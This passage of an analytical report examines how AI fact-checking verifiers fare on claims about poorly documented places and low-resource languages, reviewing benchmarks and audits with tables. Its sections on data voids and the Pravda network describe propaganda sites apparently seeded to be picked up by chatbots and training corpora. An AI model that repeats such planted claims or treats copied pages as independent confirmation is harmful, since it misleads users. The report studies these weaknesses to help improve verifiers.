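| Model and set-up | True statements marked true (of 300) | False statements marked true (of 300) | Marked unclear (of 600) | Correct when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no sources | 220 | 21 | 184 | 94% |
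| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 84 | 4 | 396 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no sources | 264 | 36 | 49 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 111 | 17 | 285 | 92% |
| Llama 3.3, no sources | 286 | 89 | 7 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3, Wikipedia | 256 | 69 | 24 | 84% |

With Wikipedia, all three models labeled fewer false statements as true, and the verdicts they gave were at least as accurate as before, but GPT-4o and Claude gave verdicts less often. The paper describes both as worse than random guessing, which is misleading, because random guessing would have produced hundreds of wrong verdicts and GPT-4o gave seven.

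The paper doesn't break the "unclear" verdicts down by region, but its totals limit how much of each model's regional gap they can explain. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o judged 57 more Northern statements correctly than Southern ones. It gave only seven wrong verdicts in total, so "unclear" answers account for at least 50 of the 57. By the same reasoning, they account for at least 63 of the 87 statements in Claude's gap. Llama rarely answered "unclear", so at least 25 of the 49 statements in its gap come from wrong verdicts. A user in Africa would therefore have got few answers from GPT-4o and more false ones from Llama.

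Wikipedia's thin coverage of Africa is a better explanation for the regional gap in Claude's results than in GPT-4o's. Claude lost 23 points in both Europe and North America and between 41 and 47 points everywhere else. But GPT-4o lost 43 points in Europe and 24 in Africa, even though Wikipedia covers Europe far better. An encyclopedia often lacks the kind of detail found in headlines, wherever the event took place.

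A current model with an ordinary search engine would probably do much better than these three did with a page lookup, because it could find the newspaper article itself. The regional gap almost vanished when the models had that article.

### Fewer verdicts for the Global South

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison without any retrieval, found a similar mix of wrong and missing verdicts. It tested nine models, the newest of which were GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The claims came from a Google database of published fact-checks, and 174 organizations had checked them. Eight models answered short questions such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim, as well as a longer prompt that told them to act as professional fact-checkers. The ninth, o1-preview, received only the longer prompt because the model was expensive to run.

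For the regional comparison, two students sorted the claims by the country they concerned or, if the claim named none, by the country of the fact-checker. They excluded universal claims, such as those about the boiling point of water. The team then drew 1,000 Northern and 1,000 Southern claims, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each group.

The study reports two main figures for each model. The certainty rate is the share of claims on which the model gave a clear verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that were correct. The table shows how much lower each was for Southern claims, as a percentage of the Northern figure:

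| Models | Fall in certainty rate | Fall in selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22–28% | 3.9% (not statistically significant) |
| Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B | 22–28% | 6–12% |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | about 12% | 6–12% |
| o1-preview | 12.4% | 6.2% |

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of claims a model judged correctly. For GPT-4o, that share fell by between 25% and 31%, and nearly all of the drop came from claims it declined to judge. The two small Llama models kept giving verdicts and made more mistakes.

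o1-preview, the only model that reasoned before answering, had a smaller gap than GPT-4o in how often it decided. At the prices of November 2024 it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, 40 times as much as GPT-4o. Reasoning has since become standard in leading models, so this is some reason to expect smaller gaps today.

Language affected accuracy less than region did. Selective accuracy was at most 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English. This comparison is rough because the English claims come from India and Nigeria as well as Britain and the United States, but it suggests that a claim's subject can matter more than its language.

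### Ten African languages

Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of subject matter by testing a model on the same claims in several languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) does this for English and ten African languages. Annotators wrote 848 health claims in English from World Health Organization articles, and native speakers translated them, so each language has the same claims and documents. A second set has about 810 claims per language on culture and news. Annotators wrote these in each language from its own Wikipedia articles and news stories, so the claims differ between languages.

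The study tests search, the selection of evidence and the final verdict separately. It scores search from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking the right documents nearer the top. On health documents in the same language as the claim, the best retriever scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 in the African languages, ranging from 0.31 in Yoruba to 0.52 in Swahili. Differences in coverage can't explain this gap, because every language had the same documents.

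The gap was wider when systems had to pick out the relevant sentences within a document. On health claims, the best score was 0.79 in English, and no system averaged more than 0.41 in the African languages. Some of this gap may come from how the team built the dataset. The translators handled claims and documents at different stages, so they may have chosen different words for the same disease. Keyword matching, which needs no knowledge of a language, also fell from 0.78 to 0.38. In the culture and news set, where claims and documents were originally in the same language, keyword matching had the highest average in the African languages (0.54) and scored higher in Shona (0.80) than in English (0.75).

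In the final step, the model received the claim and the whole document and had to answer "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". For each language, the table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model in late 2025, and the amount of text in MADLAD, a large web corpus.

| Language | Text in MADLAD | Health claims | Culture and news claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 88% | 98% |
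| Swahili | 2,400 MB | 85% | 71% |
| Hausa | 630 MB | 83% | 82% |
| Amharic | 509 MB | 87% | 84% |
| Shona | 266 MB | 85% | 74% |
| Zulu | 257 MB | 81% | 69% |
| Igbo | 251 MB | 84% | 85% |
| Yoruba | 239 MB | 82% | 81% |
| Oromo | 88 MB | 83% | 87% |
| Twi | 25 MB | 79% | 92% |
| Wolof | 5 MB | 77% | 71% |

On the health claims, the African languages average 83%, about 6 points below English, and the two languages with the least text score lowest. The 6-point gap is a fair estimate of how much language alone lowers a strong model's performance when it has the right document. It is much smaller than the gaps in search.

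The average gap on culture and news is 18 points, but the amount of text in each language doesn't explain it. GPT-5.2 scored 92% in Twi and 71% in Swahili, which has almost 100 times as much text. Each language had its own annotators and claims, so the Swahili claims may have been harder or their labels less clear.

Marking the relevant sentences in the document didn't reliably help. It lowered GPT-5.2's African average on health claims from 83% to 79% and raised it on culture and news from 80% to 82%. The paper's error analysis suggests that marked evidence makes models more cautious. They accept fewer false claims but answer "not enough information" more often.

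Many of the open models scored close to 33%, the level of random guessing. Such a low score can reflect a failure to follow the task rather than an inability to read African languages. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, failed to follow the task and scored 33% on health claims even in English. After seeing three solved examples, and with the relevant sentences marked, it reached 92% in English and 77% on average in the African languages. The language gap therefore appeared only once the model could follow the task. In Twi and Wolof it still scored below 60%.

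### Evidence in a language the model reads poorly

*AfrIFact* pairs each claim with a document in the same language. But a verifier may have a claim in English and only one good page of evidence, in Javanese. In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) tested such mismatches with 2,442 claims, each paired with a text and an image as evidence. They machine-translated the claims and texts from English into eight other languages and tested all 81 combinations of claim and text language on Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model that reads both text and images.

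| Language | English claim, evidence in this language | Claim in this language, English evidence | Both in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Spanish | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| Javanese | 48% | 48% | 45% |
| Welsh | 43% | 46% | 43% |
| Māori | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Tigrinya | 37% | 40% | 35% |

With three possible labels, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Even with evidence in English, the model beat that by only 22 points, and with evidence in Tigrinya by 4. The images were the same throughout and did not make up for text that the model could barely read.

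The language of the evidence matters somewhat more than the language of the claim, as one would expect, since the evidence is longer and contains the facts. Moving the evidence from English into Tigrinya lowered the score by 18 points in tests by Trieu and colleagues, and moving the claim lowered it by 15. For Javanese, the two losses were almost equal. These figures are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion that the language of the evidence is the dominant cause, to the point where the language of the claim no longer matters.

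Machine translation into Tigrinya is also likely to be worse than into Spanish, so some of the loss may come from garbled text. Garbled text can't explain all of it, because *ORBIT*'s method, which adjusts the model's internal representation of a language, recovered about 2 points on average for the four low-resource languages on the same translations. Two other small models lost accuracy in a similar pattern.

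Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, reports even larger differences between European languages. The study tested two small models from 2024 on 190 claims in each of four languages. For each claim, the models received the fact-checking article after a program had removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58%, 64%, 47% and 34%, respectively.

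These figures measure reading ability less well than they appear to. The claims seem to differ between languages, and none of them is true. In the Romanian set, fact-checkers had refuted 171 of the 190. A model that answers "not enough evidence" in Romanian therefore gets almost everything wrong, while one that calls every claim false does very well. The scoring is also unclear. According to the paper, only refuted claims count, but 80.00% corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 190 and not out of the 181 refuted ones in English.

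Translating the claims into English raised Llama's score from 25% to 64% for Greek and from 18% to 51% for Romanian. Shah describes translating the claims but doesn't mention translating the articles. If the articles stayed in Greek, the model could evidently use them, and the language of the claim was the bigger obstacle. That would be the opposite of what *ORBIT* found, so the two studies don't show which text is more important to translate.

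Shah also altered the evidence. Deleting 40% of the sentences most relevant to the claim lowered Llama's English score from 80% to 56%, while changing details in the same share of sentences lowered it to 22%. The model can sometimes still infer the answer from an incomplete page, but it tends to follow a page that is wrong.

### Tracing errors to missing pages, search and judgement

Pavlíček and colleagues ran Qwen 3.5 9B on 293 claims and looked for the stage at which each error arose. Annotators wrote 193 of the claims from Wikipedia, and the other 100 came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had checked, with evidence from the web.

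The verifier checked every claim twice. It first searched a tiny collection containing only the annotators' evidence, and a single search returned all of that evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It then searched all of Wikipedia for the Wikipedia claims and, for each AVeriTeC claim, an archive averaging about 730 web documents. Between the first check and the second, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% and from 74% to 57% on the two sets of Wikipedia claims, and from 65% to 36% on the AVeriTeC claims.

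The table shows where the evidence went missing for the claims that had some and that the verifier got wrong.

| Point of failure | Tiny collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search didn't find it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed on to the model | 2 | 3 |
| Passed on in full, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
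| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

In the tiny collections, where the verifier had complete evidence, 90% of its errors were errors of judgement, while 76% of its errors in the full collections followed a gap in the evidence. In use, the verifier would need better sources and search more often than a better model, but a developer who tested only on the tiny collections would conclude that the model needed improving.

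The whole increase comes from AVeriTeC's real-world claims, where errors rose from 35 to 63. For Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the number of errors was 27 in both runs, so searching 21 million passages did not increase it. All 37 cases of missing evidence are AVeriTeC claims, because the archive often lacked pages that the fact-checkers had cited. It held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims that had any, and the search returned all of the pages for only six of those 39.

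The table shows where the gaps are but doesn't prove that they caused the errors. The verifier was right about 23 of the 60 claims with a missing page, perhaps because another page had the same information. On the 39 claims with nothing missing from the archive, accuracy still fell from 67% to 33%. The evidence also differed in form between the two runs. The tiny collections held short answers written by annotators, while the archive held raw web pages, which are harder to search and read.

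More searching did not clearly improve accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches got 42% of AVeriTeC claims right, compared with 36% for a single search, but the difference could be due to chance. The agent also used about 11 model calls per claim instead of one, and it retrieved the complete evidence less often.

With complete evidence, this verifier scored 65%, far below the 97% to 100% in the New York University study and below the 66% it would have scored by answering "refuted" every time. This is partly because the model is small and partly because software rules overturned some of its correct verdicts. Without those rules, it would have scored 71%.

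The evidence was also less direct. For four claims, it showed that the story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. The fact-checkers took that as a refutation, but the model's output was that the pages contained nothing about the event itself. For other claims, the model would have had to take a further step, such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage. "Complete evidence" can therefore mean a page that repeats the claim word for word or one from which a reader has to work out the answer, and accuracy differs greatly between the two.

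### Claims that somebody has already covered

None of these studies can show how well a verifier handles a claim like the one about Rosa Mamani's clinic, because nearly all their claims came from published material. The New York University team took theirs from AFP and newspapers. Qazi and colleagues list their reliance on fact-checked claims as a limitation. The annotators for *AfrIFact* wrote claims from documents that the verifier then received.

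Newer datasets cover more countries but have the same limit. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) draws on fact-checkers in countries that tests often neglect, including Nigeria, Cameroon, Nepal and Pakistan. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets shared tasks for research teams, offers its multilingual tasks in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish and leaves low-resource languages to future editions.

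Human fact-checkers can't fill the gap. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that the world's roughly 400 fact-checking organizations publish about 110,000 checks a year, or 300 a day. They choose claims that are spreading widely, and few claims about a town of 6,000 people spread that far.

In a test built from published claims, coverage ($w \times a$ in the formula $e = w \times a \times f \times r$) is close to 1, so the test measures only $f \times r$, how well the verifier finds and reads evidence that exists. With the earlier guesses for Mamani's town, $f \times r$ is 0.63, so the verifier would handle 63% of true claims properly in a test on documented claims, compared with 25% of all true claims about the town.

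Fact-checked claims are also disproportionately false, because fact-checkers look for falsehoods. Of the 137,393 claims with a clear verdict in Qazi and colleagues' source data, 91% were false. A verifier that rejected every claim would be 91% accurate on that collection, but it would usually be wrong about chatbot answers, which are mostly true.

Knowing the support rate and the false support rate separately is therefore more useful for overseeing chatbots. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o had a support rate of 28% and a false support rate of about 1% on the New York University statements. If 90% of a chatbot's claims were true and GPT-4o checked them at those rates, 87% of the claims it failed to support would be true. For Llama 3.3, with rates of 85% and 23%, the share would be 63%. These figures average over all six regions. The same calculation isn't possible for Africa alone, because the study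 doesn't report verdicts by label within each region.

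## False and low-quality pages where few good sources exist

Most fact-checking tests give the verifier either reliable evidence or no evidence. A search about a small place can also return pages that are outdated, garbled or invented, and there may be no better page to outrank them.

### Data voids

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a data void when the available material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". They worried mainly about deliberate exploitation. As boyd recalls in *Making Sense of Data Voids*, they had noticed people surrounding new terms with their own material while a search turned up nothing else. But a void can also arise by accident. Mamani's town is one because hardly anyone has written about it.

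*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a typical case. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military denied that it had any such instructor. Until then, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so nothing already online contradicted the invented story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked the leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which news outlets had covered in many languages, all except DeepSeek's rejected the Kremlin's denials.

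False pages are more likely to mislead a verifier when there are few sound ones. If a town has two sound pages and three that repeat the same false claim, a verifier that reads three of the five at random will see mostly false pages 70% of the time. With 200 sound pages, as a capital city might have, that would happen about once in 2,300 searches. Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites rather than rank pages at random, so the capital is probably even safer than this, but ranking can't help a town that has no well-linked pages. No page mentions that Mamani used to be a nurse, so a single false page about her career would be the only evidence available.

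### Two audits of the Pravda network

The most closely studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concludes that the network is targeting AI models rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

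NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 34% of the 450 answers, rejected it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three were about claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and five closely matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

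| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to Pravda. Their results differ mainly in how often the chatbots endorsed the claims, and several differences in method could explain this. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. A third of its prompts were designed to get a false answer. AI companies also had time to respond to the publicity before the second test.

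The wording of the questions may also have mattered. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had, often with links to Pravda. Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda links in the answers. A verifier normally checks whether a claim is true, so its error rate may be closer to the lower figure.

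### Manipulation or missing information?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids more than to deliberate manipulation. They argue that successful grooming would produce links in answers to all kinds of prompts. But all 34 links came from the ten narrow prompts, and the three prompts on widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers.

This is good evidence that chatbots cite poor sources when they lack better ones. It is weaker evidence about why they repeat false claims, because only 4 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited Pravda as support. Two thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Copilot gave only 104 of the answers, so it must have linked to Pravda in almost a third of them, well above the 8% average.

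The two explanations can both be true. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many topics with few other sources, whether or not its owners have AI in mind, and a chatbot that searches for an obscure detail will find the same page. Testing chatbot answers also shows little about what has entered the training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains Pravda articles, and that a major open-weight model could sometimes reproduce propaganda from the archive almost word for word. This shows that some of the text gets through filtering, but not how often it changes an answer.

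Alyukov's team says users are unlikely to encounter this content in ordinary use because they rarely ask highly specific questions about poorly covered topics. A verifier is more likely to encounter it because it breaks every answer into specific claims, and if the answer is about a small town, all of those claims concern a poorly covered topic.

### Audits from 2026

Newer chatbots do fairly well on false stories that have already attracted attention. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. Traditional search engines failed to challenge the falsehoods more often than the chatbots did, where a search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated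 the claim. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time.

All the questions were in English, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every claim. NPR also cites a working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

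The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with invented stories but objects that this doesn't prove Russia rigged websites to cause it. The objection is fair, but a verifier that relies on a page with false claims will be wrong whatever the publisher intended.

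*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, is the audit that comes closest to the situation of an under-documented place. It used only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and each repeated the claim in about 70% of them.

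That figure includes answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on such claims. The sample of claims may be small, since GDI asked at least one question eight times. If it asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

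A verdict can also change when the same question is repeated. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Some answers said there was no evidence, some reported the Russian defence ministry's claim with or without a warning, and some presented the capture as fact. A verifier that checks each claim only once could return any of these answers.

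Models can reject some propaganda without searching. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models, without web access, 75 questions about 14 Russian narratives. Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, which fits GDI's results. But training can prepare a model only for narratives that people have already written about, and it doesn't cover current facts such as who controls a village this week.

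### Smaller languages

The evidence on languages is patchier. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's investigation *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five large European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. In a NewsGuard test in seven languages, chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. None of these is a small language, so the amount of text in a language isn't the only thing that matters. Sadeghi points to weak fact-checking, limited press freedom and the volume of state-affiliated news.

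Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group that found chatbots especially prone to citing Pravda in smaller languages, including Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, but gives no rates. The network publishes in Irish and Finnish, and some of its sites target countries such as Niger and Burkina Faso.

The risk of propaganda doesn't necessarily keep rising as languages get smaller. Propagandists need a reason to write in a language, and they may not bother with one that has only a few thousand speakers. Bad text in such languages is more likely to come from people who mean well.

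### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Greenlandic, for example, has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders have contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. Most of the articles are very short or unintelligible. Some contributors used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, later, tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who has studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete these pages. The risk of harm to the language became a main argument for closing the edition and moving anything worth keeping to Wikimedia's Incubator, a site for trial editions. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the case as the digital side of a wider marginalisation, in which Danish and English dominate higher education and many legal documents are only in Danish.

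A bad translation can mislead a verifier by changing a fact, for example by turning "the town's first clinic" into "the town's only clinic". A fluent reader would notice that the surrounding text was garbled, but a model that reads the language poorly may not.

Machine-translated Wikipedia articles can also damage the next generation of models. Wikipedia is one of the main sources of web text in many small languages. A model that learns a language from machine-translated articles will probably write it badly, and people may then use that model to translate more articles. In a large Wikipedia edition, fluent editors can break this cycle by correcting the errors, but in the Greenlandic edition that work fell to one person.

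### AI-written pages on empty subjects

AI-written pages can fill gaps in coverage in any language. Russian propagandists have run sites with names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post", partly with AI, and Sadeghi reports that chatbots mistook them for local newspapers. Boston's real newspapers can contradict a fake one, but many small towns have no newspaper to do so.

False pages can appear even when nobody intends to deceive. A travel website might have a model write a page about every municipality in a country, including the name of the mayor. The page about the capital would hardly matter among thousands of others, but the page about Mamani's town might be the first search result.

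GPT-5 mini wrote a million articles for LLMpedia, which shows how easily a program could do this on a large scale. If somebody published them as an ordinary website, searches on the many subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover might find little else.

A verifier could then check a model's claim against the same model's earlier output. Even if a different model generated the page, both models might have learned from the same old news story that Mamani's predecessor is mayor. The page would appear to confirm the chatbot's mistake, although neither model had any evidence about who holds the office today.

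### When an error becomes its own confirmation

Some loops of this kind already exist. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources. A verifier that rejects Pravda sites but accepts Wikipedia could still accept a Pravda claim that Wikipedia repeats. Chinese and Russian state media have also cited chatbot answers to support stories with no other backing, according to Sadeghi. If a chatbot took the story from state media, an article quoting the chatbot adds another page but no new information.

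Such loops mislead a verifier that counts how many pages agree. Let $L$ be how many times more likely a page is to contain a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. If $n$ pages contain the claim, they multiply the odds that it is true by $L^n$ if they got their information independently, but only by $L$ if they all copied one source without checking it.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and $L$ is 3. Five independent pages raise the probability that it is true to 99.6%, but five copies of one page raise it only to 75%. $L$ should therefore be raised to the power of the number of separate origins. That number is hard to find, because a copy may be a translation or a summary with no link to the original.

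Copying also limits what a verifier gains by ignoring known bad sites. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same false stories from other sites. GDI found a similar pattern when it removed 191 sites from Claude's search results. The number of answers in which those sites turned up fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

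### Do models notice a shared origin?

Chatbots sometimes identify state media as the source of a claim. When asked about Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. In NPR's test, ChatGPT traced the number of signatures on a supposed Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

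Chatbots also miss clear cases. In NewsGuard's audit of the Pravda network, one chatbot cited three articles from a single Pravda site to support the Truth Social story. In NPR's test, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a false story about Ukrainian soldiers. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

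The study by Alyukov and colleagues has the best figures on how chatbots describe doubtful sources. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without using it to support a false claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About two thirds either warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation outlets and campaigns. The remaining third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", as if a network of copies were an independent source.

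These are all chatbot answers, which can express more doubt than a verifier's verdict. Claude's warning about Volnoye would help a person who read it, but a verifier that has to give a single label can convey the warning only by choosing "insufficient evidence". Splitting an answer into claims could also remove the attribution. "The Russian defence ministry says its troops took Volnoye" is true and easy to support, but if the verifier shortens it to "Russian troops took Volnoye", the same pages will seem to support a false claim.

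### Missing pages and false pages

Missing pages mainly cause a verifier to fail to support true claims, whereas false pages cause it to support false ones. In the earlier invented example, the verifier supported 360 of the 900 true claims about a small town and 5 of the 100 false ones, so nearly 99% of the claims it supported were true.

If false pages lead the verifier to support 40 of the 100 false claims, only 90% of the supported claims are true, the same share as before checking. The verdict "supported" is then worthless for this town, even though the verifier finds as much good evidence as before. Mistral's 34% in GDI's audit is close to this 40% rate, but GDI deliberately chose claims that state-aligned sites promoted, so the rate for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes should be much lower.

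It may still be higher than tests with made-up errors suggest. A chatbot may have learned some of its false claims from the same pages that the verifier later finds, whereas an error that a researcher invents for a test does not come from such a page.

A false claim marked "supported" is also harder to discover than a claim marked "insufficient evidence". An editor who sees the "insufficient evidence" label knows which claim to check, and a resident of the town could settle the matter in a minute. Nobody has a reason to recheck a claim marked "supported", and if the verdict serves as a training reward, the model is rewarded for the error.

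These audits don't show how often a verifier runs into false pages, because they all start from known falsehoods. For most small towns, missing pages are surely a more common problem than false ones. Propaganda about who runs a town of 6,000 people is unlikely, but an old municipal page or a generated directory entry could easily name Mamani's predecessor. A verifier that relied on either would reject the true claim that she is mayor and support the false claim that her predecessor still is.

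## Ways to make the checks more reliable for under-documented subjects

A developer who wants better verdicts on Rosa Mamani's town has to choose a remedy for the step that fails. For example, a better search engine won't find a fact that nobody wrote down, and a new archive won't help if the verifier searches it in the wrong language.

### Searching in more than one language

If the evidence exists in another language, the obvious remedy is translation. Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *UrduFactCheck*, tested it for Urdu, which has about 232 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of online content. Their verifier searches Google and labels each claim true or false. One version searches only in Urdu. Another translates every query into English and translates the results back into Urdu. A compromise version searches in Urdu first and counts the results. If there are fewer than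 a set threshold, $\tau$, it adds translated English results:

$$E = \begin{cases} E_{\text{Urdu}} & \text{if } |E_{\text{Urdu}}| \ge \tau \\ E_{\text{Urdu}} \cup E_{\text{English}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They tried thresholds from 1 to 9 on one set of claims and chose 5 to balance accuracy and cost. The table shows their results on two other sets, FacTool-QA (233 claims) and BingCheck (142 claims), converted to support rates and false support rates.

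| Model and search | FacTool-QA, support rate | FacTool-QA, false support rate | BingCheck, support rate | BingCheck, false support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Urdu only | 63% | 37% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, threshold of 5 | 65% | 43% | 41% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, all translated | 70% | 25% | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, Urdu only | 53% | 25% | 45% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, threshold of 5 | 50% | 23% | 50% | 9% |
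| GPT-4o mini, all translated | 58% | 22% | 55% | 12% |

Translating everything raised the support rate by 5 to 14 points. It also lowered the false support rate in three of the four comparisons, but more than doubled it in the fourth. The threshold rule achieved much less. With GPT-4o, it hardly changed the support rate and let through slightly more false claims. It cost 18% more than searching in Urdu alone, while full translation cost 71% more.

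A likely reason is that the rule counts results without checking their relevance. If Google returns five Urdu pages about something else, the verifier never searches in English. A rule based on whether the pages address the claim would probably work better.

Ahmad and colleagues also sampled 60 errors from each version. They blamed missing or faulty evidence for 29 of the errors with Urdu-only search, 20 with full translation and 10 with the threshold rule. However, the threshold version made about as many errors in total as the Urdu-only one, so it must have made more errors of other kinds.

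The test probably overstates how well translation works, because the team took its claims from English datasets and translated them into Urdu. English evidence is likely to exist for such claims, but less likely for a claim about a village school in Sindh that perhaps only an Urdu or Sindhi newspaper has covered.

Developers could skip translation and use a retriever that matches texts across languages, but current ones do this poorly. When Azime and colleagues required retrievers to find the relevant health documents in all 11 languages instead of only in the claim's language, scores fell by roughly 50–70%. A retriever adapted to African languages averaged 0.22 out of 1 on this harder task, while no general-purpose one exceeded 0.13. But on culture and news, a general-purpose retriever did slightly better than the adapted one.

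Translating claims into English also helps some models more than others. In Shah's tests, Llama improved far more than Qwen, which gained only 4 points in Greek and 8 in Romanian.

*FactNet* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a perfect multilingual search could find. It compared about 1.5 billion machine-readable facts from Wikimedia's data with text in Wikipedia. It found supporting text in at least two languages for 32% of the facts, in only one language for 36%, and in none for the remaining 32%. So more than half of the facts with any supporting text had it in only one language, and a verifier would have to search in that language to find it.

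The matching program may have overlooked some facts in the missing third, and some may appear on other websites. But translation can't recover facts that aren't recorded in any language.

### Adding local news and official statistics

A verifier may lack access to documents that exist. The regional newspaper that covered Mamani's election might have twenty years of back issues behind a paywall or in a storeroom. We lack measurements of how much adding such archives would help, but under the earlier guesses for her town, full access to everything people have written down would raise the verifier's chance of finding and correctly reading evidence for a true claim from 25% to about 32%.

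That is a modest gain for the cost of scanning, converting images to text and negotiating licences. Copyright law can also restrict this work. The European Union lets research organisations mine text for non-commercial purposes, but many African and Latin American countries have few explicit exceptions of this kind.

Archives of finished fact-checks are easier to obtain. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) uses a collection of about 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages to find earlier checks of a claim, even when they are in another language. This helps when a rumour debunked in Portuguese reappears in Hindi, but few fact-checkers will have written about a small-town clinic.

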